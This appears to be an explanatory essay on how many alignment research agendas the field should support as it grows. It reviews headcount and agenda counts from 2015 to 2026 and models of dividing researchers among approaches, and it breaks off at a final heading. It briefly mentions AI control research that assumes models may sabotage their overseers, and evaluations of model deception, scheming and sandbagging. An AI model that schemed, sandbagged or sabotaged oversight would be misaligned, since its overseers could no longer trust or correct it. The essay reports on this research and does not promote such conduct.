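# How many alignment research agendas should be supported as the field grows

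## The question and its terms

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them from causing serious harm. Some researchers work on training methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the answers they prefer. Interpretability researchers try to trace which computations inside a model produce a given behaviour. Control researchers assume that a model may be trying to sabotage its overseers, and design procedures for getting useful work out of it anyway. Theorists try to prove under what conditions a training method would produce a system with a given property, such as honesty. Between 2015 and 2026 the number of people doing such work grew from a few dozen to perhaps a few thousand. The question is whether the number of separate lines of research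 should have grown in proportion, or whether the extra people should have deepened the existing lines.

This question is hard to answer partly because people in the field mean different things by "alignment". Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals that share the name. Under task reliability, an aligned system does what its users or developers want. Under social judiciousness, a system in real use does not create or worsen harmful social trends, such as polarisation. Under takeover avoidance, a very capable system does not pursue outcomes that people would reject, and so has no reason to escape their control. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016, in connection with takeover avoidance. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field by the research firm Arb Research,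 stays fairly close to that ideal. It covers technical work meant to keep future AI systems from having "large unintended negative effects on the world".

### Joining an agenda or opening one

Suppose a machine-learning engineer decides to move into alignment. She can join an existing line of research or help start one that nobody is pursuing.

Richard Ngo (2023), in *AGI safety career advice*, told people with little research experience to look first for the best mentor they could find, because alignment is "mentorship-constrained". In practice that advice mostly leads into existing work, since a mentor usually has a line of research already, though Ngo added that the best mentor might be outside alignment. John Wentworth, in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, gives a reason to work outside existing agendas. He thinks the field lacks even the right frames for its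 problems, and that finding them is a central part of the job. An independent researcher suits that job because she isn't committed to an agenda built on the old frames. Ngo also warned that most research directions fail, which is a reason not to have everyone pursue the same one, but also a reason for a newcomer to doubt that her own idea will succeed.

The argument was still going in November 2025, when Ryan Kidd (2025) wrote *AI safety undervalues founders*, drawing on his experience at MATS, a training programme that places newcomers with experienced supervisors. Kidd thought that existing lines of research such as control and interpretability could absorb many more people, but he also wanted more founders, and programmes designed to develop new agendas. One commenter replied that anyone who merely wants a bigger field can work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which "can consume tons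 of talent", and that the new organisations worth having were those whose founders had their own understanding of the problem. Both wanted more organisations, Kidd largely to help the field grow and the commenter for their independent judgement.

Funders face the same choice about whole agendas and organisations. They can fund a new one or give an established one more money and staff. People in the field call the first seeding and the second scaling.

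### Agendas, and what makes one viable

An *agenda* is a line of alignment research with shared aims and methods, often spanning several papers and organisations. The Arb Research survey uses the word in much this way. According to its *Methodology*, an agenda is held together by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Its two extreme examples are the Circuits work at Anthropic, a tightly organised effort to reverse-engineer neural networks, and "iterative alignment", the everyday work of adjusting models until they behave better. Teams at most large AI companies do iterative alignment, and nobody leads it as a whole.

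Dividing research into agendas takes judgement. The compilers split some agendas, merged others, and allowed the same work to appear under more than one. Arb Research lists a single OpenAI paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, under three agendas: one on why bad training in a narrow area can make a model behave badly in general, one on what changes inside a model during fine-tuning, and one on shaping a model's character. Someone using broader categories would count these as one agenda. Any claim that the field has "too many" or "too few" agendas therefore depends partly on who sorted them.

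A *viable agenda* must also have a stated path to reducing the risk from misaligned AI, someone able to lead the work, and enough people to test it. Control is a fairly clear example. Its path is to get useful work from models that may be hostile while preventing sabotage. Its recognised leaders include Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, and Arb Research estimates that it has between 5 and 50 full-time researchers.

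Other cases are less clear. Steven Byrnes studies the brain circuitry behind human social instincts, hoping to adapt some of it for AI. That agenda has a path and a leader, but Arb Research names only Byrnes under it and estimates a staff of one to five. Whether so few people can test the idea is a matter of opinion, and the answer probably depends on the method, since a mathematical programme may need only a few people while an experimental one needs a team of engineers. More than 500 people work on iterative alignment "in some sense", but it has no overall leader, and its path to safety depends on many assumptions, including that deception is hard for a model that hasn't practised it.

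### Headcount, breadth and depth

*Headcount* is the number of people doing technical alignment research, measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time researchers count as one. The figure depends heavily on how alignment is defined. It includes the 500 or so people adjusting commercial models if alignment means task reliability, but may exclude most of them if alignment means only preventing AI takeover.

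*Breadth* is the number of agendas the field supports at one time; the 2025 survey listed about 70. *Depth* is the number of researchers on a single agenda. Arb Research estimates that 3 researchers work on the learning-theoretic agenda (Vanessa Kosoy's attempt at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents) and 100 to 200 work on reverse-engineering neural networks.

The three quantities obey an identity:

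*headcount = number of agendas × average depth*

The identity holds only if each hour of work is assigned to one agenda, so counting the shared papers described above more than once would break it. The identity also means that growth forces a choice. If a field of 100 researchers in 10 agendas grew tenfold, it would have to add agendas, put more researchers on each one, or do both.

| | Agendas | Average depth |
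|---|---|---|
| 100 researchers, at the start | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 researchers, breadth fixed | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 researchers, breadth and depth growing equally | about 32 | about 32 |
| 1,000 researchers, breadth up tenfold | 100 | 10 |

If headcount grows by a factor *k* and breadth by *k* to the power *a*, then average depth grows by *k* to the power 1 − *a*. People who want every newcomer to join an existing agenda favor *a* = 0, while those who want the number of agendas to grow in proportion to headcount favor *a* = 1. Most of the serious dispute is about which value between 0 and 1 is right, and whether it should change as the field grows. The value could also be negative, if a field settled on one approach and lost agendas while gaining people.

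Average depth can mislead when agendas differ greatly in size. The learning-theoretic agenda has 3 people and iterative alignment has 500, so their mean depth is about 250, which describes neither. An *effective number of agendas* helps by correcting the count for unequal size or shared assumptions. A field with 70 agendas but most of its staff in five is much less varied than one with its staff spread evenly across all 70.

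### What pulls breadth up or down

Returns within an agenda diminish because early researchers take the most promising problems, so each later researcher tends to add less than the one before. The faster returns fall, the stronger the case for putting additional researchers on new agendas.

Coordination costs are the time and money spent keeping researchers informed, keeping their results comparable and avoiding needless duplication. They tend to rise with the number of separate groups, which favours fewer and larger agendas, although researchers within a very large agenda must also coordinate with one another.

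The supply of mentors and research leads also limits how many agendas a field can support. Mentors are experienced researchers who supervise newcomers, while research leads can set an agenda's direction and judge its results without supervision. If a field recruits newcomers faster than it produces leads, it cannot open viable agendas as fast as it hires, however good the returns on new ones might be.

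### A field without a paradigm

Alignment researchers often call their field *preparadigmatic*, meaning that its members do not yet agree on the central problem, the methods or what counts as progress. The idea comes from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he saw an immature science as a set of competing schools with different procedures and theories. These schools make little progress together, and each spends much of its effort arguing with the others about fundamentals.

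Work on hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently, is a good example from alignment. As Jha and colleagues point out, a researcher who wants reliable systems will count a drop in hallucination as progress. A researcher who fears takeover may object to it because it makes the system more competent without making its aims safer. The two could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the field had progressed.

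Kuhn's account supports spreading effort across many agendas in a preparadigmatic field only up to a point, since the division into schools is also why so little knowledge accumulates. In his account, agreement forms when one school solves the shared problems so impressively that it draws people away from the others. A funder who moved everyone into one agenda before then would be concentrating the field without the success that is supposed to justify doing so.

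### Rival answers and parts of one answer

Some agendas are rivals and others are complementary, although the discussion so far has treated them all as interchangeable. Rival agendas are candidate solutions to the same problem, so one success may be enough. Complementary agendas each supply part of a single solution, which fails if any part is missing.

The value of supporting several rival agendas depends on the chance that at least one works. If there are *n* of them, each with an independent chance *p* of success, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With five agendas at 20 per cent each, it is 67 per cent. A sixth raises it to 74 per cent, and an eleventh still adds about two percentage points. But new agendas need staff, and if they draw people from the old ones, *p* falls as *n* rises. The models of divided research effort that economists and philosophers have built since 1961 are largely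 about this trade-off.

Complementary agendas multiply instead. The alignment team of Britain's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, gave a worked case in the research agenda it published in May 2025. The team studies debate, a training method in which AI systems argue over a question and the winner gets the reward, on the theory that honest and accurate answers should win. To argue that such a system is trustworthy, a developer would have to defend four claims:

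- training really did teach the systems to play the game well;
- the game, played well, rewards correct answers;
- the systems go on behaving similarly once in use;
- being correct most of the time is enough for safety.

These claims need different kinds of research. The first probably needs interpretability or learning theory, because a model might avoid trying out the behaviour that training is supposed to reinforce. Complexity theorists can work on the second. For the third, UK AISI suggests continuing to train the system while it is in use.

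Suppose, for illustration, that an argument depends on four independent claims, three with a 90 per cent chance of holding and one with a 30 per cent chance. The whole argument then has about a 22 per cent chance of holding. Making one of the strong claims certain increases that to 24 per cent, while raising the weak claim to 60 per cent increases it to 44 per cent. Opening a fifth agenda that bears on none of the four claims does not change the argument's chance of holding.

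The distinction between rival and complementary agendas therefore affects how many the field should support. If agendas are rivals, a growing field always has a reason to open new ones, and diminishing returns strengthen that reason. If they are complementary, the problem determines how many the field needs, and once every part has someone working on it, additional people should mostly join whichever part is weakest. UK AISI, which was looking for people to work on its list of problems, thinks the list is long enough for the number of theorists in alignment to grow tenfold "studying solely existing problems", most of which researchers can tackle in parallel. That is close to *a* = 0 in the notation above. The institute also warns that, because the links between parts are hard to see, researchers drift towards problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test and neglect others that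 the whole argument needs. Neglecting a necessary part can make the whole effort fail, which is a greater loss than missing one of many rival approaches.

An intermediate position is that breadth is valuable only to the extent that new agendas bring new assumptions. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) contrast the older search for one extremely dependable technique with defence in depth, in which developers stack several protections, each meant to suffice by itself. Ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If they all fail in the same conditions, the joint failure rate is still 10 per cent, the same as for one technique. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of their weaknesses. They would often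 prioritise a less reliable technique that fails in different conditions over a more reliable one that fails alongside the rest.

Stacking also requires that the techniques fit together, and some may not. Human feedback and interpretability-based methods combine easily with the way companies now train models. Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a system that explains the world without acting in it, would need a new kind of training. Dung and Mai say that only substantial experiments could show whether it combines with the other techniques. An agenda like that may be more useful as a backup if the current approach runs into trouble.

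Researchers disagree about which agendas belong in which class, and the same agenda can belong to different classes depending on the plan it is part of. Fully reverse-engineering neural networks might once have looked like a complete solution. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, now regards interpretability as one layer of defence among several. In the debate plan, interpretability would help support a single premise. One reader of the UK AISI agenda did not expect debate to work at all, but thought many of the subproblems it had turned up would be useful anyway.

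## How many researchers and agendas there were, 2015 to 2026

Nobody keeps a complete register of alignment researchers, so every figure for the field's size is an estimate. The most detailed estimates come from Stephen McAleese, who put the field at about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) put it at about 600 in September 2025. Both figures are for technical AI safety, which is somewhat broader than alignment. His list includes firms that protect AI systems from attack and a group that forecasts AI progress.

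### McAleese's list of organisations

McAleese lists every technical AI safety organisation he can find, notes the year it started, and guesses its number of FTEs from its team page, LinkedIn, and what its people have published. For each year since 2010, he adds up the organisations in existence and their FTEs, and fits an exponential curve to each series. The curves grow by 24 per cent a year for organisations and 21 per cent for FTEs.

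McAleese's text gives 70 organisations and 629 FTEs, with 67 organisations and 604 FTEs still active in 2025. The table below it gives a total of 645 FTEs, but its rows add up to 629, so the staff figure in the text is correct. The table has only 69 rows, however, not 70. The mismatch is probably left over from a correction. A commenter noticed that Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other, and McAleese said he would remove the duplicate. Apart now has one row, with 30 FTEs.

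Most of these organisations are tiny. The median has 5 FTEs and the mean is about 9. Thirty-nine of the 69 have five or fewer, and together they employ about a fifth of the total. The five largest are:

- the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50;
- Anthropic, with 40;
- METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, with 31;
- Google DeepMind, with 30;
- Apart Research, with 30.

Those five account for 181 FTEs, or 29 per cent. The term "organisation" is also loose here, since Steven Byrnes has his own row and 48 of the FTEs work at MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which mostly train or host other researchers.

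### The years before the count

The figures for earlier years are much less reliable. McAleese had no record of past team sizes, so he used each organisation's current size for every year since it began. His estimate therefore gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year the company started.

This method gives 56 FTEs for 2015, at five organisations. A commenter who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were then doing what he would have called research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed that his own figure was too high and suggested that it might be more realistic to assume each organisation started with one FTE and grew linearly to its present size, the rule he had used in 2022. Applied to the 2025 table, that rule gives about 25 FTEs for 2015, 11 of them at DeepMind. This fits the commenter's guess, but McAleese pointed out that the rule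 fails for organisations that grow quickly and then stop.

The choice between the two rules determines whether the field appears to have split up faster or more slowly than it grew. Between 2015 and 2025, the number of active organisations in the table rose from 5 to 66, about thirteenfold. If each team's size stayed fixed, headcount rose elevenfold and the average organisation shrank from 11 people to 9. If teams grew in a straight line, headcount rose 24-fold and the average organisation grew from 5 people to 9. In the notation introduced earlier, with organisations standing in for agendas, *a* is about 1.1 under the first rule and 0.8 under the second. The straight-line rule is probably closer to the truth, because it at least allows for organisations that start small.

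The same problem affects the fitted curves. Team sizes are held fixed, so average team size can change only when an organisation closes or when new ones are larger or smaller than the old ones. The curves therefore can't show whether older organisations were hiring. The number of organisations seems to have grown faster than staff (24 per cent against 21), but that isn't good evidence that groups were getting smaller.

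The curve from McAleese's 2022 estimate predicted 484 active FTEs for 2025, about 20 per cent below the 604 he later counted. Some of the shortfall may be growth he didn't foresee, but some comes from organisations he missed the first time. His new table implies 386 FTEs for 2022, compared with the roughly 300 he estimated then, although its fixed team sizes inflate the 386.

Another commenter noticed that McAleese always revised his estimates for past years upwards. In 2022 he estimated that there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but by 2025 he put the 2016 figure at more than 100. The commenter thought this was because each new count finds people who had already been working for years. If that continues, the true total for 2025 would be 50 to 100 per cent above the present figure, or between 900 and 1,200. McAleese replied that he had added organisations but had also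 changed the rule for past team sizes. The new rule would raise the old figures even if he had overlooked nobody, so the commenter's range is better treated as an upper estimate.

### From six hundred to a few thousand

Any people missing from McAleese's count are most likely at the AI companies. One reader was surprised at how few safety researchers he counted at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese said he counts teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, but conceded that many other staff might sometimes work on safety too.

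The figure of 40 people for Anthropic looks low, because Arb Research's survey for 2025 lists 13 safety teams there, including interpretability, control, character and model welfare. That would be about three people per team. Some of the 13, such as trust and safety, may fall outside McAleese's definition, but several would have to be excluded for 40 to seem plausible.

Figures quoted in 2026, such as "a few thousand researchers", are several times larger than McAleese's, and training programmes were forecast to take 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year. Growth can't explain the difference, because at 21 per cent a year, 604 FTEs in 2025 would become only about 730 in 2026. No newer organisation-by-organisation count seems to have appeared, so the gap must come mainly from differences in what people are counting.

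Counting by agenda gives a total in the thousands. Of the 74 entries in Arb Research's survey, 63 have an estimate of FTEs, usually a range such as 10 to 50. The low ends add up to about 1,140 and the high ends to about 2,870, taking "100+" as 100. These totals count some people more than once. The entries for "pragmatic interpretability", which applies simple tools to immediate safety problems, and "other interpretability" list the same ten people and the same estimate of 30 to 60 FTEs, so those FTEs may well be counted twice.

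Widening the definition of the work to include the 500 or more people who do iterative alignment brings the upper total to about 3,400. Whether they belong in the count depends on which of the competing definitions of alignment one uses.

The number of fellows is also larger than the number of FTEs they supply. If 2,000 to 2,500 fellows each worked full time for three months, they would supply 500 to 625 FTEs over the year, and they would need mentors during those months. Projects with many part-time contributors also have more people than FTEs. A 2022 overview, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, reported about ten people working on one research project about truthful AI, but they might have amounted to far fewer than ten FTEs.

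The figure of about 600 FTEs at recognised safety organisations in 2025 is compatible with a few thousand people doing some kind of safety work in 2026. The narrower figure is more useful for questions about agendas, because a fellow who leaves after three months doesn't add much to an agenda's depth, but it is probably an underestimate.

### Counting agendas

Arb Research has published its survey three times. Counting the entries in each edition gives:

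- 49 agendas in 2023, plus 5 organisations whose work was too varied to classify;
- about 47 agendas in 2024, plus about 20 such organisations;
- 74 agendas in 2025, with the large AI companies in a section of their own.

The compilers themselves say "~70" for 2025. The number of listed agendas did not grow in 2024 and then rose by about 27 in a year, at least partly because of the compilers' methods. The section on evaluations, or tests of what models can do or tend to do, had three entries in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) and twelve in the 2025 review, which accounts for a third of the increase. Much of this testing already existed in 2024, when the compilers listed over 100 FTEs under a single entry for capability and safety evaluations.

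The compilers also sorted the 2025 edition more by type of solution, whereas earlier editions often gave an entry to a particular laboratory or researcher. They spent about two hours on each entry instead of one, and collected about 800 links, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. They explained the increase by saying "We looked harder and the field has grown," but the three lists don't show how much each cause contributed. *Methodology* estimates that the field grows by around 20 per cent a year, and warns that the 2025 categories are specific to that year.

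The total can easily change without anyone changing what they work on, because it depends on how agendas are grouped. The 2025 edition has separate entries for tests of deception, of scheming (long-term deception in pursuit of a hidden goal), of sandbagging (underperforming on purpose), of hidden messages in a model's output, and of whether a model knows it is being tested. Grouping all five as one agenda would give a total of 70, and counting only the survey's main headings would give 7. Splitting entries raises the total, as happened when iterative alignment went from one entry in 2024 to separate entries for work done during and after a model's initial training.

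The names listed are also an unreliable guide to which agendas are active. In 2023, *Appendices to the live agendas*, a companion to that year's edition, listed debate among apparently dead ideas, with a note that it now went by other names. By 2025 debate had its own entry again. Byrnes's agenda had an entry in 2023 but was missing when the 2024 edition came out, though he had been working on it throughout. The compilers restored it after he mentioned the omission in the comments.

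No comparable catalogue seems to exist for the years before 2020. McAleese's table lists 5 organisations founded by 2015 and 13 by 2019, but organisations and agendas don't match one to one. The nearest early substitute is Evan Hubinger's 2020 overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. Each proposal was a complete plan for training a safe system, and several reused the same parts, so 11 isn't really a count of agendas either.

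### Researchers per agenda

Dividing McAleese's headcounts by Arb Research's agenda counts gives a rough series for depth.

| Year | Headcount (FTEs) | Agendas | Researchers per agenda | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 25–56 | 5–10 | 3–11 | every cell |
| 2020 | 80–154 | 11 | 7–14 | every cell |
| 2023 | 380–520 | 49 | 8–11 | headcount, and so depth |
| 2024 | 480–605 | about 47 | 10–13 | headcount, and so depth |
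| 2025 | 600–1,200 | 74 | 8–16 | upper headcount, and so upper depth |
| 2026 | 730–3,000 | 75–90 | 8–40 | every cell |

The low headcounts for 2015 and 2020 assume that organisations grew linearly, and the high ones assume that they were already their present size. The low figures for 2023 and 2024 assume steady growth from 300 in 2022 to 604 in 2025. The high figure for 2025 is double McAleese's total, to allow for the people the commenter argued were missing. For 2026, the low headcount extends McAleese's trend and the high one takes "a few thousand" to mean 3,000. The agenda count for 2026 assumes growth of 0 to 20 per cent.

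Between 2023 and 2025 the table shows roughly ten researchers per agenda and no clear trend. That would mean breadth kept up with headcount, with *a* close to 1. The evidence is poor because the result depends on the jump to 74 agendas. If the compilers had kept the three evaluation entries of 2024, the count for 2025 would have been 65 and the depth 9 to 18. The two sources also differ in scope, since Arb Research lists agendas pursued by commercial training teams whose members McAleese mostly leaves out.

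Arb Research's staffing estimates suggest that the average agenda has gained staff. Leaving out iterative alignment, the 39 entries with a staff figure in the 2023 edition total about 440 FTEs, or 11 per entry. The 63 entries with a figure in 2025 average between 18 and 46. But the compilers mostly gave single numbers in 2023 and mostly wide ranges in 2025, and double counting probably rose as they divided the field more finely. They also call the survey shallow. A reader from AE Studio, which has an entry in the 2025 edition, found that three of the papers listed for it had invented titles, which the compilers have since replaced. Staffing estimates such as "10-50" FTEs are harder to check than titles.

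Iterative alignment is the most troublesome entry to count. The compilers put it at about 1,000 FTEs in 2023, at "1000+" in 2024, when they also labelled it a "non-agenda", and at more than 500 in 2025. Commercial training teams can hardly have halved while the industry expanded, so the definition or the guess must have changed. Adding those 500 people to McAleese's 604 raises the headcount by 83 per cent but barely changes the number of agendas, so average depth in 2025 rises from 8 to 15 even though nobody has joined any of the other agendas.

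### Correcting for size

The effective number of agendas deals with unequal sizes directly. If *s* is an agenda's share of the total headcount, then

*effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of s² over all agendas)*

Ten agendas with 10 per cent each have squared shares of 0.01, which add up to 0.1, so the effective number is 1/0.1, or 10. If one agenda has 91 per cent and the other nine have 1 per cent each, the sum is 0.829 and the effective number is about 1.2. Squaring gives the large agendas most of the weight, so very small ones have little effect on the result.

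McAleese assigns each organisation to one of 17 categories, which can stand in for agendas.

| Category | FTEs | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 31.8% | 0.101 |
| Interpretability | 122 | 19.4% | 0.038 |
| Evaluations | 100 | 15.9% | 0.025 |
| Language-model safety | 87 | 13.8% | 0.019 |
| Reinforcement-learning safety | 29 | 4.6% | 0.002 |
| Twelve others | 91 | 14.5% | 0.003 |
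| Total | 629 | 100% | 0.188 |

One divided by 0.188 is 5.3, so by this measure the 17 categories are about as varied as five equal ones. The twelve smallest, which include AI control, agent foundations (mathematical work on what an agent is) and brain-like AI, together contribute less than 2 per cent of the sum.

Treating McAleese's largest category, "miscellaneous", as a single agenda makes the field look more concentrated than it is. McAleese describes the category as mostly experimental work that is hard to put anywhere else, and its 16 organisations include groups as different as Google DeepMind and LawZero, which is developing Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI. If each of the 16 counted as its own agenda, the effective number of agendas would be 10.4. McAleese also puts all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs under interpretability, which is a smaller distortion.

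Arb Research's finer categories give a very different effective number, about 34 for the 63 agendas with a staffing estimate, using the midpoint of each estimated range. Grouping the same 63 agendas under the survey's seven main headings lowers it to 3.7. An effective number therefore means little without its list of categories, and comparing two years requires the same list for both, which the three editions don't provide.

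Including iterative alignment changes the effective number of agendas even more than it changed the average. Counting it as a 64th agenda, with 500 FTEs, halves the effective number from 34 to 17. With the 1,000 FTEs given in the earlier editions, the effective number would be 8. These figures correct only for the agendas' sizes, and also correcting for shared assumptions would lower them further.

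## 1961 to 2010: models of dividing researchers among approaches

Whether a field has too many research agendas depends on what a new one would add compared with putting the same people on an existing one. Economists and philosophers have modelled this comparison since about 1960, with examples from Air Force procurement, chemistry and medicine. None of them was writing about alignment, so some of their assumptions may not apply to it.

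### Trying several designs before choosing one

In the late 1950s, economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, argued that the Air Force should often start several competing designs for a new system instead of picking one on paper. Nelson (1959) put this argument in mathematical form in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*. In the 1961 journal article that followed, Nelson credited the idea to many RAND colleagues.

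Nelson assumed that the early stages of a project are cheap and that the planner learns a good deal from them about which design is best. The planner can then start several projects and drop most before the expensive stage. He concluded that this makes the most sense when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, is quite unsure which design is best, and can build prototypes for a small fraction of the cost of the whole system.

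An invented example shows how the best number of projects depends on uncertainty. Suppose the values of finished aircraft designs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $10 million, and a prototype reveals a design's value exactly. Building two prototypes and choosing the better design yields an aircraft worth $5.6 million more, on average, than building one. A third prototype adds $2.8 million and a fourth $1.8 million, so if each costs $2 million, the Air Force should build three. If the standard deviation were twice as large, it should build six.

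An alternative to testing designs in parallel is to try them one after another. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) reexamined Nelson's findings and concluded that mixing parallel and serial trials is more profitable. He also found that supporting more approaches is more worthwhile when the eventual benefits are large and when any single approach is unlikely to work. But serial trials take time, and researchers who expect dangerous AI systems within a few years think they have little time.

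Nelson's argument also supports breadth only temporarily, with many agendas opened while they are cheap and most of them closed when the evidence comes in. Two people working on an alignment idea for a year cost little, but it's much less clear that they would learn enough to justify closing or expanding the agenda, because alignment has no test as informative as a test flight.

### Dividing a fixed workforce

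The philosopher Philip Kitcher considered a community with one problem and two ways of attacking it. In his example, chemists want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can study it with X-rays or build models of it from toy parts, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work. Each chemist therefore makes the rational choice and uses X-rays. But only the toy models could have revealed the structure, so the chemists never find it.

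Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, supposed that *n* people using a method find the answer with probability

*p* × (1 − e^(−*cn*))

where *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff and *c* measures how quickly it responds to extra people. If *c* is 0.1, ten people realise 63 per cent of a method's potential and 23 people realise 90 per cent. Kitcher also assumed that the workforce is fixed and that everyone can recognise a right answer. To keep the algebra short, he assumed that the two methods can't both succeed. With *N* people in all, the best number to put on the better method is

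*N*/2 + ln(*p*₁/*p*₂) ÷ 2*c*

If X-rays have a 60 per cent chance of success, toy models have a 20 per cent chance, and *c* is 0.1, a community of up to 11 chemists should put everyone on X-rays. A community of 50 should split roughly 30 to 20. The gap between the two groups stays at 11 people as the community grows. With 3,000 chemists, almost half should therefore work on toy models, even though that method is a third as likely to succeed, because adding more people to X-rays would by then make almost no difference.

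Kitcher didn't think this curve fits every method. Some might need a critical mass of people before they make much progress, so their chance of success would rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. In his model of this case, if each of two methods needs 30 people to reach its full potential, a community of 30 should put everyone on the better one, and a community of 60 or more should staff both fully. For sizes in between, the best split depends on how much better one method is. On this model, a growing field should therefore add agendas in steps, and a small field can be right to support only one.

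He also worked through a choice between rival theories, where concentrating has an advantage that the chemists' problem lacks: if everyone backs the true theory now, nobody wastes years on the false one. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the chances that each theory is true, *u*₁ the value of everyone having worked on the true theory, and *u*₂ the smaller value of settling the question with a divided community. If *p* is the chance that a well-staffed true theory overcomes its current problems, dividing is better when

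*p* × *u*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂) × *u*₁

If the odds are 60 to 40 and *p* is one half, dividing researchers is worthwhile as long as *u*₂ is more than 40 per cent of *u*₁. If the odds are 90 to 10, it is never worthwhile. So the case for breadth is strongest when researchers can't tell which of their field's theories is right.

### Whether researchers would divide themselves

Kitcher's planner can assign people to either method, but most scientists choose their own work. Kitcher therefore imagined a second country, whose chemists care only about winning a prize. Everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning, so each person's chance falls as more chemists join the same method. The chemists keep switching until neither method offers better odds. If *c* is large enough, this happens when the number of chemists using each method is roughly proportional to its promise.

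With 200 selfish chemists and the same odds as before, about 150 would use X-rays and 50 would build models. The ideal split is about 105 to 95. But with this many chemists, both methods are close to their full potential under either split, so the selfish chemists have a 79.9 per cent chance of success, compared with 80 per cent for the ideal split. The high-minded chemists would all use X-rays and have a 60 per cent chance of success.

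In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens extended this idea to the way science gives out credit. Under the priority rule, whoever makes a discovery first gets nearly all the credit, however close the others were. Strevens explained the rule as a way to allocate effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible, and showed that it is especially efficient where a second success adds little to the first. Alignment doesn't fit that condition very well if developers stack techniques, as Dung and Mai propose, because the second technique is then a backup for the first.

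Romero (2017) argued that the rule also discourages replication. Strevens's allocation is efficient only if the first reported success is real, and scientists who get no credit for coming second have little reason to check it.

Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) made the broadest objection in *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor*, arguing that Kitcher's and Strevens's assumptions are unrealistic. When they weakened those assumptions in simulations, the results didn't hold up, and under some conditions they reversed. Kitcher had already defended one of the assumptions, that scientists know each method's odds. He argued that scientists often have a rough sense that a method has too many people, or too few to get anywhere, and that exact probabilities idealise this. The defence works fairly well for a planner, who only has to make an estimate, but less well for the selfish chemists,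 who each need to know roughly where the others are working.

Even in Kitcher's model, self-interest can fail to divide researchers well. If each method needs a critical mass of researchers and everyone has started on X-rays, a lone chemist who leaves to build molecular models will achieve nothing, so nobody leaves. Kitcher's remedy was laboratory directors, who can take their whole staff with them when they switch. In alignment, a funder or the head of a training programme could do the same by moving ten people at once to a new agenda, which ten people deciding separately might never start.

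### Searching without a map

The same two philosophers had earlier built a model in which nobody knows the odds. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon 2009) places simulated scientists on a grid of 10,201 squares. Each square is one way of studying a topic, with its own questions, instruments and background theories. The square's height represents the importance of what a scientist would learn there. The grid has two hills surrounded by flat ground, where the scientists start at random places.

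Weisberg and Muldoon compared three rules for moving. Controls ignore one another and keep going while the ground rises. Followers move to the best neighbouring square that someone has already visited. Mavericks prefer squares that nobody has visited.

| | Runs in which 10 scientists found both summits | Share of the hills that 400 scientists explored |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 24% after 500 steps |
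| Followers | 0% | 17% after 1,000 steps |
| Mavericks | 99% | 90% after 200 steps |

Followers did badly because they circled on one another's trails, often without reaching a hill. Ten mavericks took 80 steps on average to find both summits, while ten controls typically took thousands.

Adding mavericks helped much more with exploring the hills than with finding the summits. Doubling their number from 100 to 200 cut the time needed to find the summits only from 37 steps to 33. But the share of the hills they had explored after 200 steps rose from 10 per cent with 10 mavericks to 55 per cent with 100 and 90 per cent with 400. A field that needs only the single best approach therefore stops benefiting from extra people sooner than one that needs to understand the full range of approaches.

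Weisberg and Muldoon recommended a few mavericks among many followers. Adding 10 mavericks to 400 followers raised the explored share from 17 to 28 per cent, which they attributed partly to followers picking up the mavericks' trails. But 10 mavericks without followers explore 12 per cent in the same time, so the mavericks' own work may account for most of the gain. The argument for having followers at all came from outside the simulations, in which research costs nothing. Weisberg and Muldoon pointed out that real mavericks would be expensive because they can't borrow other people's techniques and equipment.

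Critics have attacked both parts of the recommendation. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, argued that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best way to search, and that the apparent benefit of mixing strategies came from errors. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, noted that the 2009 model implies that everyone should be a maverick. She blamed implausible modelling choices and built another landscape, in which a mixture of explorers and people who follow up their finds largely has the benefits Weisberg and Muldoon wanted to show. The general idea probably survives, but the original percentages are poor evidence for any particular ratio of new agendas to old ones.

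### Keeping an unpopular idea alive for a while

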